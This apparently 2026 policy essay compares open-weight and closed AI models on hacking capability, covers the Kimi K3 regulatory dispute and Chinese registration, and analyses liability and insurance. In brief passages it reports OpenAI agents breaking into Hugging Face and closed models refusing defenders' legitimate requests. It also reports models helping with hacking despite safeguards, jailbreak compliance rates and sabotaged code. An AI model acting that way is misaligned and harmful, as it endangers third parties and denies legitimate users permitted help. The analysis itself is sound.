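Epoch's figures come from its running list, *Open-weight models*. The four-month lag in general ability amounts to eight points on Epoch's capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The longer test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated network had nobody defending it.

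Zvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that longer tasks are more relevant, since a serious attack requires a model to combine many steps. Epoch's October result for hacking also suggests a gap of six or seven months. Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which a developer cannot train for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be because the private testers used outside hosting companies that ran the open models badly.

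A lag of this size gives defenders some time before attackers get an equally capable open model. In the earlier example, a company took 30 days to write a patch and its customers took another 60 to install it. With those 90 days set aside for patching, a four-month lag leaves defenders about 30 days to find each flaw, and a seven-month lag leaves about 120.

Mythos Preview, a closed model, marked an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. If open models trailed by four to seven months, an open equivalent would have arrived between August and November, but AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which appeared in July, did not repeat it. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2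 at hacking but fell far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Withholding the strongest models does not prevent attacks that a freely available model can already carry out.

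The same lag also limits how long a closed developer can charge high prices. Dean Ball said in June that a laboratory recovers its costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Open-weight models can save customers a lot of money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. For 100,000 such tasks, a start-up would pay about $1.5 million with Claude Opus 4.6 and $612,000 with GLM-5.2. The discount varies a good deal between open-weight models. Kimi K3 costs more to run than GLM-5.2 and is only modestly cheaper than the leading closed models.

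### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 17 July, Ball, a former White House adviser who by then worked for OpenAI, posted six observations about the model, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full. The two that angered people most were about investment and the government's likely response.

Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because "in the end, open-weight models deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and chips. If a new model earns an extra $200 million for each month in which no free model matches it, shortening its lead from four months to two cuts that extra income from $800 million to $400 million, so investors would put less into the next model. The reasoning is sound, but the effect may be small, since open models were already only about three months behind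 in October 2025 and the building boom continued. Open models also let more people build on existing work, which speeds up the use of AI even if it slows progress at the frontier.

Ball guessed that the Trump Administration would "at some point realize" that its best strategy was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk around the use of open-weight Chinese models." He suggested that agencies could warn of possible backdoors, and added, "It needn't be that well justified." Banks and other regulated businesses would then avoid the models. "I'd assume they will do some version of this," he wrote.

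David Sacks described the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" as "completely unacceptable", according to Newcomer's *High stakes battle over China policy*. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* quotes his broader charge that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition."

Ball's passage is a prediction, but it also reads like advice, because he calls the approach the administration's best strategy and describes a "happy middle ground" between too little risk and too much. He did not ask for a ban, and wrote in the same post that he might be fine with open models at Kimi K3's level of risk. In a later statement that Zvi reproduces, he said the national security implications of open frontier models would soon become too severe without a breakthrough in safety, but "I don't think we're there yet". He also wrote that he does not like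 governments' growing caution.

Ball's prediction had some basis. Axios reported within days that Kimi K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist. The White House had considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped both plans.

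Amodei answered the charge on 27 July in a statement on open weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that a ban would protect American companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead supports keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. OpenAI said that progress in China was no argument against openness, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

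Neither company publicly asked the government to eliminate open models, so Sacks's charge goes further than the record. But both would gain from milder measures. Axios reports that advocates fear treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on models that other developers built independently. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that the government alleges chip smuggling and the use of fraudulent accounts, both of which it can punish whether or not the resulting model is open.

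Sacks's allies included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, which backed a letter of 24 July defending downloadable models. Nearly 200 start-ups also warned that restrictions would raise their costs and strengthen the largest vendors (TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*). The industry letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". These companies have interests of their own. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run open models (Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

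A ban would also be hard to apply. The Atlantic Council asks how it would treat a Chinese model running on an American company's own servers, or one that an American start-up had improved. The encryption controls were similarly hard to apply once PGP was abroad. A ban on commercial use could still change what banks and hospitals buy, so it would change the market more than it would limit criminals' access to Kimi K3.

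### The security case for limits

Amodei's best argument for limiting some open models concerns biological weapons. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to get, while vaccines and other defences take years to reach everyone. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model helps attackers more, and nobody can take the model back once it is published. He wants testing to determine whether a given model poses this danger.

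After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on the closed frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack, so its staff ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Supporters of openness cite the case, which shows that safeguards can block legitimate defenders and that an open model can help when closed ones refuse. It does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

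Kimi K3 seemed to warrant monitoring more than a ban. The writer Zvi, who worries more than most about open weights, guessed that there was about a 10% chance people would regret its release and about a 2% chance it was a serious mistake. But he expected a Chinese model to reach Mythos's level by the end of 2026 unless Beijing intervened.

Some dangers come from a model's Chinese origin rather than its openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* collects the evidence. When CAISI used common tricks for getting around safeguards in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. In a 2026 test by Booz Allen, three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told the user worked for the American government. But OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as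 well as every DeepSeek model. There is also no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. These findings may give a hospital good reason to avoid a particular Chinese model, but they don't justify restricting open weights in general.

### Who should decide what is safe

Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European arm, thinks many people in the leading laboratories sincerely worry about safety. But he objects that the same companies are spending enormous sums, seeking money from investors, and losing their advantage to cheaper open models. "They don't have huge moats," he told Tom's Hardware, adding that governments should not let them "form a safety cartel". He prefers public rules such as the EU AI Act, along with competition rules that stop companies from locking in their customers.

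Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, adds in the same article that the calls to slow down came at a "very suspicious" time, as Chinese models were undercutting American prices. The timing is weak evidence, because Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, before Chinese open models threatened OpenAI's business, and had turned against compulsory approval by 2025, when those models were a threat.

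Von Thun's argument is stronger because it holds even if everyone is sincere. A company that honestly believes its competitor's product is dangerous is still a poor judge of it. This supports having a public body set and run the tests, but not exempting open models from them. The EU rules he praises do not exempt the most capable open models.

### Trading antitrust relief for open models

AI laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants more American open models, and proposes requiring any laboratory that uses the safe harbour to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

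The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. When a company publishes its weights, any cloud provider can offer the model, and competition among them pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

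The published models would have to be recent to compete. If the best Chinese open model is four months behind the frontier, an American model published a year after its launch would be eight months behind the Chinese one, and few developers would switch to it. The laboratory would therefore have to publish after about four months, just as its period of high profits was ending. Defenders would also have only those four months to prepare. The institute admits that the range between models too weak to matter and models too dangerous to publish is narrow.

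The exchange could still be worth trying, because a modest American model with a reliable release date would help a start-up that does not need the best one. Its weakness is that it ties two unrelated benefits together. If two laboratories need to warn each other about an escaped agent, the public gains from the warning whether or not they publish anything. Congress could allow such warnings unconditionally and ask for open models only in return for wider cooperation.

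### Registration in China

China, the source of most of the leading open models, also requires official clearance for AI services. Since August 2023, a company offering the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company should test its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers should be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse. Political content comes first on the standard's list of risks.

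The system has let start-ups into the market as well as large firms. The first group of models that officials cleared, in August 2023, included one from Baichuan, a start-up founded that April, and 302 services had registered by the end of 2024. A company that builds an app on an already registered model can use a simpler local procedure, which probably helps small developers considerably. The registration figures count only the companies that succeeded, and no one has measured how many gave up or never applied.

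Developers have released many open-weight models under this system largely because its rules apply to public services inside China. A laboratory that only uploads its weights for others to download does not need to register, though Moonshot must register its own chatbot. China's experience therefore shows that an approval rule for services can coexist with many competing developers and frequent open releases, but it is little evidence of what would happen if publishing the weights themselves required approval, as it would under some American proposals.

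Chinese companies have other reasons to publish. Ball lists a shortage of chips for serving customers, a national habit of aggressive exporting, and the small number of foreigners who would pay for a Chinese model behind the frontier. The same rules would not necessarily produce the same result in a country whose developers lead the market and sell access at high prices.

Registration seems to have influenced the models mainly where officials test them. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when people downloaded the weights and asked in English. DeepSeek's models were also very bad at refusing malicious requests, and Kimi K3 helped testers with hacking without objection. A licence can apparently change how a model behaves even after publication, but testing for political obedience is unlikely to protect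 against cyberattacks.

The Chinese government could also start restricting open releases. American start-ups that depend on new Chinese models would then lose access to them, even if Washington did nothing. According to a list of headlines compiled by the Hoover Institution, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials were consulting companies about how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technology.

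The US government also cannot easily test Chinese models before they are released. Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for the voluntary US review. A US approval rule could keep a model off American cloud services, but it could not stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing it. Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, since an engineered virus would threaten its own people too.

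## Liability for harm and its effect on small and large firms

David Sacks would rely on product liability, not official approval, to hold AI developers to account. It is unclear whether this would favour small firms. A large firm can afford lawyers and survive a judgment that would close a small one, but a small firm with few assets has less to lose in a lawsuit.

### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

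Under negligence, a firm pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Under either rule, the firm can pay no more than the money and other assets it has.

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, an expected cost of $10 million. A firm with $10 billion in assets would bear that whole cost. A firm with $5 million in assets would lose everything in an accident, but its expected loss is only $50,000. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause.

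Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and halves the risk, preventing $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it saves the rich firm $5 million but the poor firm only $25,000, so the poor firm does not buy it. The poor firm would also launch the product for an expected profit of $2 million, even though the expected harm is five times as large.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that a negligence rule reduces this problem, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Under strict liability, the safeguard in the example is worth buying only for a firm with more than about $200 million in assets. Under negligence, if a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it removes the firm's whole liability, so $100 million in assets is enough. A firm with less than that has no financial reason to buy the safeguard under either rule.

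Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys cover for a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have borne.

### Dangerous work and small firms

A large company can exploit this limit by leaving dangerous work to a small one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease years after workers are exposed, by which time a small employer may have closed. Their regressions linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors of the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found that small firms' production rose in industries where hazardous materials exposed employers to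 lawsuits.

These results count against the claim that liability simply keeps small firms out. They do not show that the small firms were serious competitors, since some may have existed mainly to shield a larger company from lawsuits. Companies may also have moved some of the work to avoid inspectors from the federal workplace safety agency that Congress created in 1970.

Oil and gas wells show a similar pattern. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little money were especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. The transferred wells kept producing similar amounts, but their new owners were less likely to plug them at the end of their lives. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

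In 2001, Texas required drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to compare small and large drillers before and after the change. Small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers' record hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

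The Texas rule therefore made drilling safer and increased large firms' share of it, largely by ending an advantage that small drillers had gained from putting drinking water at risk.

Compulsory insurance can still exclude firms that ought to operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that a firm may be unable to pay the premium in advance even when its activity is worth more than the harm it risks. In the earlier example, full coverage would cost at least $10 million, so a start-up with $5 million could not buy it, even if its product would later earn $30 million. Shavell concludes that the best requirement may be for less than full coverage. He also warns that insurance can make a firm less careful if the insurer cannot observe the firm's precautions.

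### When patients sued the supplier

Lawsuits can also hurt small firms by deterring large companies from supplying them. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, whose polymer made up about five cents' worth of each implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the implants. It won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

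DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers. Many of the others demanded that customers promise to cover any legal costs and prove they had the insurance and assets to do so, which would be hardest for a small firm.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had attracted the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to the other devices after 1990. The shortage of materials is a more likely cause than patients' loss of confidence in implants, because American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials abroad. The decline affected firms of all sizes, but the polymer suppliers'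 own innovation did not fall significantly.

In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually after four to five years. Galasso and Luo treat this part of their analysis as illustrative, since other things may have changed during those years. They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer failed implants.

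Liability can encourage innovation as well as discourage it, because it rewards firms for inventing safer products. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which greater liability was associated with more research spending or more patents. In a later study of lawsuits against device makers, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they found that firms, including those that had not been sued, introduced fewer new products in the affected categories. The decline did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow. The implant case was unusually damaging because so many firms depended on a few suppliers that could easily leave.

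### The relief that aircraft makers and nuclear operators obtained

American shipments of light aircraft fell from almost 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, although fuel prices and a large stock of used aircraft had also reduced demand. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986, resumed production. Annual shipments recovered to about 2,800 by 2000, although the economic boom of those years would have helped anyway.

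The act helped established manufacturers most, because Cessna and Piper had many thousands of old aircraft still flying, any of which could lead to a lawsuit. A newcomer had no old aircraft for the act to cover. Cirrus delivered its first certified aircraft in 1999, so the act would not begin to protect it until 2017.

The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft was too old for its manufacturer to be sued, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. That result is hard to apply to AI because the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack often has no control over the model.

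Nuclear operators obtained a cap on their total liability under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957. The owner of a large reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The insurance and these contributions together provide about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that sum, and Congress decides how to compensate victims for the remaining damage.

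This arrangement gives every operator a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, in addition to the shared reputation that Rees described. It also shows that a liability cap can help newcomers. In 1957 there was hardly a nuclear industry to protect, and companies were reluctant to build reactors while one accident could bankrupt them. However, the cap shifts the risk of the worst accidents to the public, so operators have less reason to prevent them.

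### Whether frontier AI developers can pay, and whether insurers would help

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI developers could pay for $20 billion in damage, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon very likely could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, with revenue of roughly $30 million and $100 million, probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might have been able to raise the money from investors. Both have grown greatly since mid-2025, when Trout's figures date from, so they are now more likely to be able to pay.

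Even so, Trout does not think a lack of assets is the main reason developers take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. Shavell's model includes only a firm's current assets, but a founder who expects to own part of a trillion-dollar company has much more to lose. Trout puts more weight on the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and the benefit competitors get from safety research they did not pay for.

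Insurers might correct some of this by charging careless developers more, refusing to cover them, inspecting their work, or paying for safety research that helps all their customers. But insurers have underpriced risks to win business and encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information. Ordinary policies already cover many small AI accidents, such as a chatbot's false statements. They generally exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, so catastrophes are largely uninsured.

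Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance only for catastrophes that harm people outside the developer's business. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its members, would cover a few major developers. A developer could not satisfy the rule by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in such rules but did not fund the paper.

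The nuclear industry's mutual insurer is an encouraging precedent because it charged safer plants less, but insurance could be too expensive for small AI developers. If a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage, fair insurance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 25% for a laboratory that earns $80 million. Limiting the insurance requirement to a few major developers would spare the laboratory, but it would also leave out the firms least able to compensate victims. Trout expects insurers to be most reliable at correcting that problem.

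### Whether following the rules should protect a developer

Amodei wants new regulation to leave existing liability intact. In a passage that Zvi quotes, he writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault. Complying with a safety law would not by itself protect a company from liability. He also rejects Sacks's view that liability is enough without regulation.

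A developer could publish its safety framework, file every report on time and still ignore a warning that the legislature had not foreseen. If compliance shielded the developer from liability, it would have little reason to act on the warning. Amodei opposes such a shield even though it would save Anthropic money, but the negligence standard he favours is milder than strict liability.

Others propose a safe harbour, which protects a developer from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. In 2025 Dean Ball proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from claims over their customers' misuse of a model. California's SB 813 started from a similar idea, but the final law makes an audit only one piece of evidence in court. The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect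 developers when professionals such as doctors rely on their systems, if the developers publish specified technical information.

Supporters of shielding certified developers from liability reasonably argue that developers need to know in advance what the law requires, and that a jury may judge a decision by its outcome. Companies could also be more willing to accept voluntary audits in exchange for this protection. But the certifier would have to keep raising its standard as models improved, because certified developers would have no legal reason to exceed it.

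### Current lawsuits and bills

Much of the litigation over AI and physical harm concerns chatbots and vulnerable users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the start-up that runs the Character.AI chatbot, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including one against Google as a component supplier. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI for negligence and for selling a defective product. OpenAI denies responsibility.

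Like the lawsuits against DuPont, the claim against Google targeted a company much richer than the one that sold the final product. If courts often hold suppliers liable, model developers may refuse to serve start-ups in risky fields such as mental health, or require them to carry insurance. Developers would give up more than DuPont did by refusing customers, since selling access to models is their main business.

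Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue over defective designs and missing warnings. Both this bill and the RISE Act will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

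The European Union's revised product liability directive applies strict liability to defective software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a small firm's software goes into a larger company's product, the directive lets the two agree that the larger company will not recover from the small firm the compensation it has to pay victims.

### Open-weight developers and their users

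The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects a volunteer, but not necessarily a company that publishes a model to attract paying customers. Atkinson would hold open developers to the same legal standards as closed ones.

The same liability standard could affect developers of closed and open-weight models differently. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. The developer of a closed model can show a court that it monitored its users and banned suspicious ones. The developer of an open-weight model can defend only what it did before publication, such as its tests and its decision to release the weights. American courts often excuse a company when someone else deliberately commits a crime with its product, but less readily when the company should have foreseen the crime.

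Under strict liability, an open-weight developer might have to pay for harm from every copy, including copies that others had altered. Meta could afford to pay but earns nothing directly from downloads, so like DuPont it might decide that it was safest to stop supplying the product. A laboratory with few assets would have less reason to stop, and American courts would struggle to collect damages from a laboratory in Beijing. Strict liability could therefore remove open models from the companies best able to compensate victims while leaving other companies' open models available.

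Congress could protect open-weight developers from liability, as it protected suppliers of implant materials in 1998. But a frontier model may itself have dangerous abilities, whereas DuPont's polymer was an ordinary material with many safe uses, and its customers designed the implants. A sensible exemption would therefore require outside tests before release and exclude developers that published a model despite clear evidence of serious danger.

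### Which designs help newcomers

The table uses the worked example to compare the designs. It shows what each firm would expect to pay in damages, premiums and certification fees under strict liability for a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm. In this example, insurance premiums equal expected claims, and certification costs $2 million and gives complete protection.

| Rule | Firm with $5 million in assets | Firm with $10 billion in assets |
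|---|---|---|
| Liability with no cap or insurance rule | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Damages capped at $100 million | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $100 million | $1.04 million | $10 million |
| Voluntary certification with a safe harbour | $50,000, because it would not pay to be certified | $2 million |

All three designs improve the large firm's position relative to the small one. The cap and the safe harbour save the large firm millions and the small firm nothing. Compulsory insurance raises the small firm's cost about twentyfold and leaves the large firm's unchanged. But the small firm pays so little under ordinary liability only because its victims would receive almost no compensation. This makes compulsory insurance the easiest of the three to defend, although it is the hardest on newcomers.

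In practice, insurers would also charge for their own costs and for the uncertainty of covering a firm with no safety record. If no insurer would cover a start-up, it might have to deposit the full amount in cash, which can cost a firm 10% or more of that amount each year. A legislature could reduce these costs by matching the required cover to what a system can do, letting small developers buy it through a public pool, and letting them pay premiums as they earn revenue. A start-up would then need little cover for a harmless product but would still have to pay for the risk of a dangerous model.

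The table leaves out legal fees, which can ruin a small firm even if it wins. DuPont's defence cost about $61,000 per lawsuit. A safe harbour could therefore help newcomers if certification were cheap and judges could dismiss weak claims early.
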